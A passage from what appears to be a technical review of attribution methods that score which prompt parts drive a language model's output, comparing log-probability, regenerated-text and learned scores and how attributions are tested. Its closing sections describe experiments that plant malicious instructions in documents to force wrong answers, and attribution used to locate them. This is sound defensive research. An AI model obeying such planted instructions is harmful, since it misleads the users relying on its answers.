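| Log-probability and a text-only score | 0.43–0.58 | 0.44–0.47 |
| Two text-only scores | 0.68–0.95 | 0.77–0.89 |

The text-only scores agree with each other much more than with log-probability. This doesn't show that they are right, because they all start from regenerated text. BARTScore and SUMM, whose correlation was 0.95, even used the same second model, DistilBART itself.

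Paraphrases may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of score, and the decoding rule may also contribute. The models always chose the most likely token, so each altered prompt produced a single response, and the researchers did not average over several. A sentence can therefore matter without changing the output. If removing it lowers the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.94 to 0.51, the model still writes "Tuesday" and a text-only score gives the sentence zero, while the log-probability falls by 0.61 nats. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in probability can change the whole answer.

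Attributions from log-probability did well in deletion tests under each of the several scores used to measure the results. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore recommend log-probability where it is available. Among the scores that can be used without it, they found that BERTScore approximated it most closely on the summaries.

Human judges, by contrast, favoured BERTScore. The researchers showed news articles and DistilBART's summaries of them to 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company, with the text coloured by attribution score. 57% said the BERTScore version better explained how the model had produced the summary, 35% said the log-probability version did, and the rest saw no difference. When asked which they preferred, 64% chose BERTScore and 31% chose log-probability.

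The paper takes this as a sign that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. The study supports a weaker conclusion because, as the researchers acknowledge, it measured only how faithful the explanations seemed. Participants could see which passages resembled the summary, but not what DistilBART would have written without them. A highlight on a passage with the same meaning as the summary looks convincing whether or not the model relied on that passage.

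### When the interface returns only text

Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns no probabilities, so their scores have to be computed from the text. Some interfaces list the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step, but this may not be enough. Removing an important sentence from the prompt can push the original token off that list, so its log-probability is missing when it matters most.

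*SMA* (2025), a method for auditing systems that answer from retrieved documents, also fits a linear surrogate to the similarity between new and original outputs. One of its suggested similarity measures is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share. Using BLEU brings back the paraphrase problem, since "On Tuesday" and "The day after Monday" share no words.

Another option is to ask the model which parts of the prompt it used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rank the parts of news articles by their importance to its own summaries, and compared its rankings with those of a linear surrogate based on BARTScore. They then removed the top-ranked parts and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change, where higher is better. The surrogate scored 12.7 and DeepSeek-V3 10.5 on XSUM, but the gap was smaller on a second news dataset, at 14.1 to 13.5. The test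 also used BARTScore, which favours the surrogate.

### Sampling noise

With random decoding, a researcher has to estimate $G$ from a limited number of responses. If $s_x^2$ and $s_{x'}^2$ are the variances of $g$ under the original and the altered prompt, the standard error of a leave-one-out score from $n$ independent responses to each is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_x^2+s_{x'}^2}{n}}$$

For a yes-or-no test with pass probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. With 100 responses to each prompt in the Tuesday example, the standard error is 0.05 for A and 0.04 for B. That is precise enough to show that A matters a lot (0.681) and B little, but not whether B's effect of 0.006 is real. Halving the error takes four times as many responses, so a standard error of 0.003 for B would take about 20,000 responses to each prompt.

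Part of this error doesn't affect the ranking. Every leave-one-out score is a difference from the same estimate for the full prompt, so sampling error in that estimate shifts all the scores by the same amount.

Regeneration also takes much more computation than teacher forcing. For a prompt with 20 removable sentences, leave-one-out on a fixed response takes 21 forward passes. Regeneration with 100 samples for each of the 21 prompts takes 2,100 complete responses, which the model has to generate token by token.

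Rare behaviours are the hardest to measure by sampling. If a model reveals a password in one response out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples contain no leak. When a behaviour has a small probability $p$, the relative error of an estimate from $n$ samples is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so reducing the error to 10% in this example takes 100,000 samples. Teacher forcing gives the log-probability of one wording of the leak in a single pass, however unlikely that wording is, but it doesn't cover other wordings.

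Where probabilities are available, a researcher can reuse responses to the original prompt by reweighting them:

$$G(x')=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x')}{p(y\mid x)}\,g(y)\right]$$

Without B, "On Tuesday" gets a weight of 0.107/0.660 = 0.16 and "It is on Tuesday" gets 0.790/0.243 = 3.25. Averaged over responses to the full prompt, these weights give 0.897, the same as regeneration. Each response takes one teacher-forced pass per altered prompt. The same formula can help with rare behaviours if the researcher samples from a prompt that makes the behaviour common and reweights to the prompt of interest. The estimate becomes unreliable when the two prompts lead to very different responses, because a few samples with huge weights dominate the average.

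### Shapley values with a random value function

Sampling causes an additional problem for Shapley values. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) studies how sampling affects three properties that Shapley values normally have. Efficiency is the same as completeness in Integrated Gradients, here with the empty prompt as the reference. Symmetry means two parts with the same effect in every combination get the same share. The null-player property means a part with no effect in any combination gets zero.

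Efficiency fails if the model answers again each time the formula uses a combination's score. In the usual proof, the scores of intermediate combinations cancel because each is added to some shares and subtracted from others. Separate answers to the same prompt may get different scores, and then they don't cancel.

In the Tuesday example, suppose that each call returns one response, and that the model always answers Tuesday when A is present and never does when both sentences are missing. With only B present, it answers Tuesday 22% of the time. If it doesn't answer Tuesday in the B-only draw used for A's share, A gets 1. If it does in the separate B-only draw used for B's share, B gets 0.5. The shares then sum to 1.5, although the score rose only from 0 to 1.

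Naudot and colleagues show that symmetry and the null-player property still hold, but only conditionally. A part gets zero if the measured scores with and without it are equal in every combination. With sampled responses they rarely are, so a sentence with no real effect will usually get a small positive or negative share by chance.

They analyse caching as a remedy. The program stores the first score for each combination of parts and reuses it, which restores all three properties. For ten parts, caching also reduces the number of calls from 10,240 to 1,024.

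However, caching hides the randomness without removing it. In the example, if the stored response for B alone doesn't say Tuesday, A gets 1 and B gets 0. If it does, each gets 0.5. The scores sum to 1 in both cases, but which scores A and B get depends on a single sampled response. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is in use.

Averaging several responses per combination reduces the noise, but it doesn't restore efficiency if the program draws new responses each time it scores a combination. If the program instead stores the average of, say, 50 responses for each combination and reuses it, the shares add up exactly and depend much less on chance.

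In the accompanying experiment, gpt-4.1-mini named the likely disease behind a list of symptoms, and each answer was scored by its embedding similarity to the original answer. Cached Shapley values stayed closest to the uncached ones as the number of symptoms varied, while leave-one-out fluctuated more. But the uncached values used as the gold standard were themselves random, so the comparison measures agreement between the methods rather than their accuracy.

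### Gradients

Regenerating the answer also rules out plain gradients. A slight change in the prompt's embeddings either leaves a sampled token unchanged or switches it to another, so there is no useful derivative to backpropagate through the text.

The expected score itself does change smoothly, and its gradient has a simple form:

$$\nabla G(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[g(y)\,\nabla\ln p(y\mid x)\big]$$

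A researcher with access to the model's weights can therefore sample responses, compute the gradient of each response's log-probability, and average the gradients, weighting each by $g(y)$. Every paraphrase that passes the test contributes. But this estimate is noisy as well, and each sampled response needs its own backward pass.

### Learning a score from the model's responses

Rezaee and colleagues try to avoid repeated sampling by training a substitute for the model. Their method, ESCI, works on whole sentences and needs only text. It first trains a network to assign each prompt-response pair an energy, a number that should be low when the two belong together. Energies don't have to sum to a fixed total over all possible texts, so the network needs no normaliser.

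The training data are 20,000 prompts, each paired with the target model's response. The network learns to give these pairs lower energy than false pairs, which are mainly of two kinds. Some pair a prompt with an answer by a human or another language model, which teaches the network to recognise the target model's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of a response to a different prompt, which teaches the network which sentences go together.

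A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that account for a given response sentence. For a prompt $x$, a selection $x_S$ and a target sentence $y_T$, it minimises

$$E(x_S,y_T)-E(x\setminus x_S,\,y_T)+\lambda\,|S|$$

where $E$ is the energy and $|S|$ the size of the selection (during training, the network uses weights between 0 and 1 instead of a strict selection). The selected sentences should fit the target well, the remaining ones should fit it badly, and the last term keeps the selection small.

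After training, ESCI explains any number of responses without calling the target model again. Training takes 20,000 calls, while the researchers' version of LIME needs up to 1,000 calls per prompt. At that maximum, LIME uses more calls than ESCI after 20 prompts.

For the main test, language models wrote short biographies from lists of facts in the WikiBio dataset. The researchers prompted the model once with only the selected sentences and once with only the others, and measured how well each new biography preserved the target sentence. The table shows the difference between the two scores on three measures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where higher is better.

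| Method | Entailment | Embedding similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, BERTScore of regenerated text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words and numbers | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Ratings by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ratings by Llama itself | 0.066 | -0.099 | -0.147 |
| Random selection | -0.244 | -0.107 | -0.180 |

ESCI clearly beats random selection and Llama's own ratings, but LIME with regenerated text beats it on every measure. On a second model, Gemma-2-9B, ESCI also scored lower on entailment (0.228) than the model's own ratings (0.289). ESCI's main advantage is that it needs few calls.

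The results also don't support the objection to token likelihoods. On the entailment measure with Llama, LIME based on the log-likelihood of the original sentence scored 0.149, higher than LIME based on regenerated text. Leave-one-out on the log-likelihood scored 0.123, also above ESCI. Paraphrases should have put likelihoods at a disadvantage here, because the entailment measure tests meaning.

The task may have left little room for paraphrase, since a biography mostly repeats the names and dates in the prompt. The objection should matter more for open questions. The published comparison on HC3, a dataset of such questions, covers only agreement with other models' ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave ESCI's top sentence one of its two highest scores for 75% of GPT-4o Mini's responses.

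ESCI's energy also doesn't measure only content. One HC3 question asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and ends with "Explain like I'm five". For one sentence of the answer, ESCI assigned 82% of the credit to that instruction and 18% to the question, while GPT-4o assigned the instruction none. The answer used a box of cookies as its example, so the instruction shaped both its wording and its content.

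Finally, the energy network learns mostly from ordinary pairs of prompts and responses, and only occasionally from responses to altered prompts. It can therefore learn that two sentences tend to occur together without learning what the model would write if one were missing. For this reason, Rezaee and colleagues call their attributions observational rather than causal.

### The second model's judgement

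Any score for meaning depends on the method used to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Entailment and embedding similarity are both meant to assess meaning, but they gave opposite results in the table above. ESCI's selections were better than those from word matching by entailment (0.108 against 0.060) but far worse by embedding similarity (0.023 against 0.240).

The Tuesday example shows one way this can distort an attribution. Suppose a similarity model gives these scores for resemblance to "On Tuesday":

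| Response | Similarity |
|---|---|
| "On Tuesday" | 1.0 |
| "It is on Tuesday" | 0.9 |
| "On Monday" or "On Friday" | 0.8 |
| "It is on Monday" or "It is on Friday" | 0.7 |
| A response that starts with "Sorry" | 0.1 |

The expected similarity is 0.930 with the full prompt, 0.578 without A and 0.866 without B, so A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.06. A's score is about five times B's here, compared with about 100 times under the test for the right day. A loses credit because an answer with the wrong day still counts as similar, and B gains credit because the similarity model gives the longer wording a lower score.

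Real answers contain many such near misses. In one WikiBio sample, the prompt gives a baseball player's birth year as 1969, but Llama writes 1968. The two sentences differ by one digit, so an embedding would probably place them close together even though only one is true.

Incident logs pose a similar difficulty. In *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)*, Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2026) give an example with five log entries, one of which records an attack. A language model identified the attack, and the researchers then tried to find the entry its answer came from. Using cosine similarity, they got a harmless entry about a program starting up. Using a language model as a judge, they got the right entry along with the harmless one. Cosine similarity here compares a source with a response, while MExGen compares two responses, but in both cases the texts can be nearly identical except for the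 detail that matters.

Entailment models are better suited to such details, but the way researchers use them can add errors. These models normally choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral, but Rezaee and colleagues drop the neutral option and rescale the other two. If a new biography never mentions the birth date, neutral would be the right label for a sentence about that date. Without it, the score depends on which of two wrong labels the model rates as more likely. This may partly explain why ESCI's target sentences still scored 0.512 on average after the researchers had removed the selected facts. Rezaee and colleagues attribute the result to models' ability to fill in plausible text from memory.

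When the question is about a single fact, a narrow test avoids most of these problems. A short program can check whether a response contains "Tuesday", and anyone can see what it counts. But it would also accept "The meeting is no longer on Tuesday", so someone still has to read a sample of the responses.

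## How to test an attribution made with a given score

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons for an answer, so researchers test attributions indirectly. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) describes the principle behind most of these tests, that changing an important part of the input should change the model's prediction a lot. The tester also has to choose an output score to measure that change. What the test can show depends on whether this is the same score that the attribution method divided among the parts of the input.

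### The common tests

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests. The top-$k$ log-probability drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring parts of the prompt together and measures how far the log-probability of the original response $y$ falls:

$$\ln p(y\mid x)-\ln p(y\mid x_{\setminus \text{top-}k})$$

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) checks the scores of all the parts. The tester removes random sets of parts and, for each reduced prompt, adds up the scores of the parts that remain. This sum serves as a prediction, and LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities:

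$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{p(y\mid x_{S_j})\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\phi_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $S_j$ is the set of parts left in the $j$-th reduced prompt and $\phi_i$ is the score of part $i$. Spearman correlation depends only on order, so LDS is the same whether the tester records probability, log-probability or log-odds. This makes LDS a fair way to compare attributions on those three scales.

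The deletion tests described earlier plot how an output score falls as parts disappear in order of importance, and RISE is the area under that curve. An insertion curve starts from an empty or masked prompt and shows how the score recovers as the parts return in the same order. RISE can measure this curve too, but here a high value is good. If the curve has heights $c_0,\dots,c_K$, the area is

$$\frac{1}{K}\Big(\frac{c_0+c_K}{2}+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}c_k\Big)$$

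*FRInGe* (2026), which attributes image classifiers' predictions, uses this formula for MAS. MAS also compares the model's response at each step with the share of the attribution still in the input, and penalises a mismatch. If the first sentence removed held 80% of the attribution but removing it caused only 30% of the total fall, the attribution may rank the sentences correctly but gives that sentence too large a share.

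Using probability or log-probability can change how these areas compare, because each area adds up scores from different prompts. Suppose that deleting two parts in the order given by one ranking leaves the response with probabilities of 0.5 and then 0.001, while a second ranking gives 0.3 and then 0.1. The second ranking has the lower average probability (0.20 against 0.25), but the first has the lower average log-probability (-3.8 against -1.8).

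Published tests use different scales. Walker and Ewetz plot the probability of the original output, and Yuan and colleagues plot the geometric mean of its token probabilities. *DEX-AR* (2026), a method for models that combine images and text, plots perplexity, which is 1 divided by that geometric mean. Perplexity rises as the response becomes less likely, so a larger area under the deletion curve in that test indicates a better attribution.

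### Tests that favour a method by design

If leave-one-out uses log-probability as its output score, no method can beat it on the top-1 log-probability drop. This test measures how much the log-probability falls when the top-ranked part of the prompt is removed, and leave-one-out ranks the parts by that same drop. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an oracle for this test. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, similarly write that in theory no other method should beat Value Zeroing in deletion tests based on the change in probability. Value Zeroing blanks out a token's internal representation and measures the effect. Their own deletion tests count how often the predicted label changes, which may weaken its advantage.

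Zhou and Shah searched directly for the ranking that does best on a test. They scored each ranking by the average fall in a film-review classifier's output during deletion, minus the average shortfall during insertion. Their search reached 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.469 for leave-one-out and 0.006 for random rankings. Conversely, they point out that for any attribution method, someone can define a test on which it scores best, such as closeness to that method's own output.

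The researchers found little sign that rankings optimised for one test do badly elsewhere. The rankings also did well on average on other removal tests, and were competitive where the researchers knew which words mattered. So optimising for the test does not necessarily make a method bad. But the tests were run on attributions for classifier labels, so they could not show whether a score for generated text measures the right thing.

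The Tuesday example shows how the choice of score can decide the winner. The table gives the fall in three test scores when the tester removes the top-ranked sentence.

| Top-ranked sentence | Log-probability of "On Tuesday" | Log-probability of "On Tuesday" minus that of "On Monday" | Probability of answering Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the meeting is on Tuesday) | 1.78 | 3.00 | 0.681 |
| B (answer in few words) | 1.82 | 0 | 0.006 |

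An attribution of the log-probability ranks B first and does best on the test that measures log-probability. An attribution of the contrast with Monday ranks A first and does best on the other two tests. Both attributions are correct for the scores they use, but these results don't show that either score was the right one to choose.

The same caution applies to DeltaTrace, which divides up the summed log-probability and outperformed other methods on a test of that same score. Yuan and colleagues even define an attribution as faithful if removing its top-ranked tokens makes the response's likelihood drop faster. Their method, VTRACE, uses measured drops in log-probability to set the overall credit for images and text.

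That step can't explain all of VTRACE's success, because it doesn't change the order of the tokens within the image. When the researchers deleted only image tokens on MMStar, a set of visual questions, VTRACE still had the lowest RISE, at 0.352, compared with 0.384 for the next best method. With text included, the figures were 0.180 and 0.204.

### The Attribution Contract's rule

Nguyen's rule is that the tester should alter only the features that could receive credit, hold fixed whatever the attribution held fixed, and measure the change in the same output score. For example, to test which prompt sentences mattered for "Tuesday" given the prefix "On", the tester removes sentence A or B, leaves "On" in place, and measures the change in the log-probability of "Tuesday".

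An attribution that gives B 1.82 nats means only that B made the exact words "On Tuesday" about six times as probable. Regenerating the response without B tests a different claim. The model would probably write "It is on Tuesday", so a tester who checks only the day would see no change and might wrongly reject the attribution.

The rule prevents unfair failures, but following it won't reveal a bad output score. With the averaged raw logit, A scored -0.5 in the original Tuesday model and +1.0 in the second model, which gives the same probabilities as the original for every prompt. A tester following the rule would remove A and measure the averaged raw logit again. It would rise by 0.5 in the original model and fall by 1.0 in the second, so both attributions would pass perfectly, even though they give A opposite signs in two models that write the same text.

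### Completeness and expert routing

As a test, completeness measures the gap between the sum of the shares and the total change in the output score, relative to that change:

$$\frac{\big|\sum_i \phi_i-(f(x)-f(x'))\big|}{|f(x)-f(x')|}$$

where $x'$ is the reference input. Sarpong and Commey note that methods built to satisfy completeness pass this test trivially. So would a method that gave 20 sentences one twentieth of the total each.

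Integrated Gradients should be complete for smooth functions, but a mixture-of-experts model such as OLMoE isn't smooth. In some layers, a router scores subnetworks called experts for each token, sends the token to the few that score highest, and mixes their outputs using weights based on those scores.

As Integrated Gradients moves from the reference input to the real one, the mixing weights change gradually, and the gradients include their effect. But at some points one expert replaces another, and the output can jump. The gradients just before and after a jump don't include it. If the score rises smoothly by 1 along the path and also jumps by 2, the total change is 3, but the shares add up to only 1. Taking more steps along the path doesn't recover the missing 2.

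Nguyen's runs with the selection of experts held fixed support this explanation. The gap was smaller with fixed experts than with normal routing for all 60 questions at 50 steps, and for 57 of them at 200 steps. With fixed experts, the median gap fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200 steps. The same code was accurate to within 0.001% on a linear model, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly in pilot tests, although how clearly the two settings differed depended on the model.

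Despite the large gaps with normal routing, the rankings beat random rankings for 91% of the explained tokens in deletion tests and 78% in insertion tests. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with the advantage over random rankings (-0.26 for deletion and -0.22 for insertion), so a larger error in the total went with only a slightly worse ranking.

The tests can disagree because deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the tokens. An attribution can miss half of the total change and still rank the tokens well. However, beating a random order is an easy test to pass, and a user who wants to read the shares as nats also needs them to add up to the total change.

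### How much text each perturbation keeps

Deletion tests usually remove the same number of tokens for every method. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) instead adapts two "soft" tests to generated text. Both zero out token embeddings at random, and each token's attribution score, between 0 and 1, sets its chance of being kept. Soft-NS measures how well the model's prediction is preserved when important tokens tend to be kept, and Soft-NC measures how much the prediction changes when they tend to be removed.

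The researchers first considered using the probability of the generated token as the test score. They found that it often fell almost to zero whichever tokens were missing, so it was hard to use for comparing methods. They therefore measured the change in the whole next-token distribution with the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_v\big(\sqrt{p(v)}-\sqrt{q(v)}\big)^2}$$

The distance runs from 0 to 1. Removing A in the Tuesday example moves the distribution at step 2 by 0.49. If $H_0$ is the distance after zeroing every embedding, then

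$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\,H_0-H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{keep}}$ and $H_{\text{remove}}$ are the distances when important tokens tend to stay and when they tend to disappear. Higher is better for both. The change made the tests usable, but it also means that they can judge an attribution of one token's logit by its effect on every other token.

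In January 2026, Huang and Chan pointed out that a method that gives high scores to most tokens can do well on Soft-NS without identifying the important ones, because it keeps more of the text. In tests on IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 8 for Value Zeroing, and came second of eight methods on Soft-NS.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

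$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.34 without changing their order. All methods now keep the same expected share of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the curve. The table shows the effect on the IMDb results. The two Soft-NS columns use different scales, so only the order within each column is comparable.

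| Method | Words kept before correction | Original Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's method) | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Attention weights and Value Zeroing moved from the bottom two places to the top two, and random scores fell to last place. The original ranking mostly reflected how much text each method kept.

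Even after the correction, no method was clearly best on Soft-NS across five datasets and two models. On SST2, a set of short film reviews, random scores had the highest corrected Soft-NC for one of the models, so in that test the measure did not distinguish real attributions from noise.

### Unnatural prompts

Removing text also creates prompts unlike the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) evaluates explanations by keeping between 5% and 50% of the tokens. Keeping 5% of a 200-token prompt leaves ten scattered tokens. If the probability of the response drops sharply, the cause may be the missing evidence, or it may be that the model handles fragmented text poorly.

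In Huang and Chan's results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, random scores had a corrected Soft-NC of 1.89 for one model. This means that zeroing part of the text moved the prediction, on average, almost twice as far as zeroing all of it, which is hard to explain by lost evidence alone.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness only for a stated set of changes to the input. The attribution must predict the effects of those changes, and the changed inputs must be of a kind the model can handle. For masking, the model must have seen masked text during training. The requirement is sensible, but most deployed language models don't meet it, and retraining one would produce a different model from the one being explained.

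For an ordinary model, a tester can delete whole sentences, which usually leaves readable text, or swap in plausible alternatives. Using a different kind of replacement in the test than in the attribution method also helps, because otherwise the two can share an error. Walker and Ewetz use end-of-sequence tokens to replace sentences in both their deletion tests and their version of leave-one-out, while ReAGent uses text that another model predicts. With CAGE on Qwen 3 8B and MoreHopQA, leave-one-out had a RISE of 0.230 and ReAGent 0.233, so any advantage from using the same replacement as the test was probably small in that case.

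### Testing the score itself

To compare two output scores, a researcher can change only the score and keep the method, prompt parts and reference prompt the same. The researcher then needs a standard for judging the results that doesn't come from any of the scores. The October 2026 tests with invented facts in training documents had such a standard, because the researchers knew which documents stated each fact.

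To test an attribution to a prompt, researchers can plant text that causes a known output and check whether the method finds it. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted text at five random places in long documents, instructing the model to give a particular wrong answer. They split each document into 100-word passages and used each method to select the five most responsible for that answer. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, 94% of the passages selected by TracLLM contained planted text, compared with 72% for ContextCite, 68% for Shapley values and 17% for leave-one-out.

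Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy leaves four others that can produce the same answer. Its low scores are correct if the question is whether any single copy was necessary. Planting causes therefore also requires deciding what counts as a cause. Scoring each passage by the probability of the answer with only that passage present reached 94% here. But in another test, where the wrong answer required two planted texts, this approach found only 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%.

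These methods all used the probability of the output as the score, so the comparison tests how they divide that probability among parts of the prompt. The same setup could compare scores if one method were run three times, using log-probability, a contrast between the wrong and right answers, and regenerated text. A score that consistently led to the planted instruction would be suitable for finding similar instructions, but it might still miss subtler influences, such as a misleading adjective.

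Some planted texts should have no effect, or a method could pass by flagging anything that looks suspicious. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives a model outside information that points to a particular answer and records whether it influenced the model. It measures how often the model's own statements leave out information that influenced it, and how often they credit information that didn't. Accuracy is 1 minus the average of these two error rates, so a model that always claims to have used the information gets 0.5. The same measure would work for attribution scores if a score above a chosen threshold counted as a claim that the text had an effect.

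An attribution can also be tested by what the model writes after the prompt is changed. For each score, the researcher removes the part it ranks first, samples new responses, and checks a property chosen in advance. In the Tuesday example, removing A would make the right day appear much less often, while removing B would hardly change how often it appears. This would show that the contrast with Monday predicts the model's answers better than the log-probability of "On Tuesday" does. If the chosen property were brevity, B would matter more. If removing a part has no effect, that part may still have influenced the original response, because the model may have reached the same answer from another source in the prompt.

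Zhou and Shah argue that explanations should be judged by how useful they prove in a task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for example, gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest for one of its answers, and asked it whether the answer was correct. The model's judgements were more reliable than when it saw the whole context. In another test, the model answered questions again using only the top-ranked sentences, and its answers improved on both datasets tested.

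These results show that the selected sentences were useful, but not that they caused the original answers. A search engine that never ran the model might also have found sentences that help to check or answer a question. People's preferences, such as those for BERTScore explanations, also don't show what caused the answers.

Detecting planted attacks avoids this gap because the task is to find what caused the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted malicious instructions into the context and attributed the resulting responses with ContextCite, which uses log-odds. The inserted text ranked first in more than 95% of cases.
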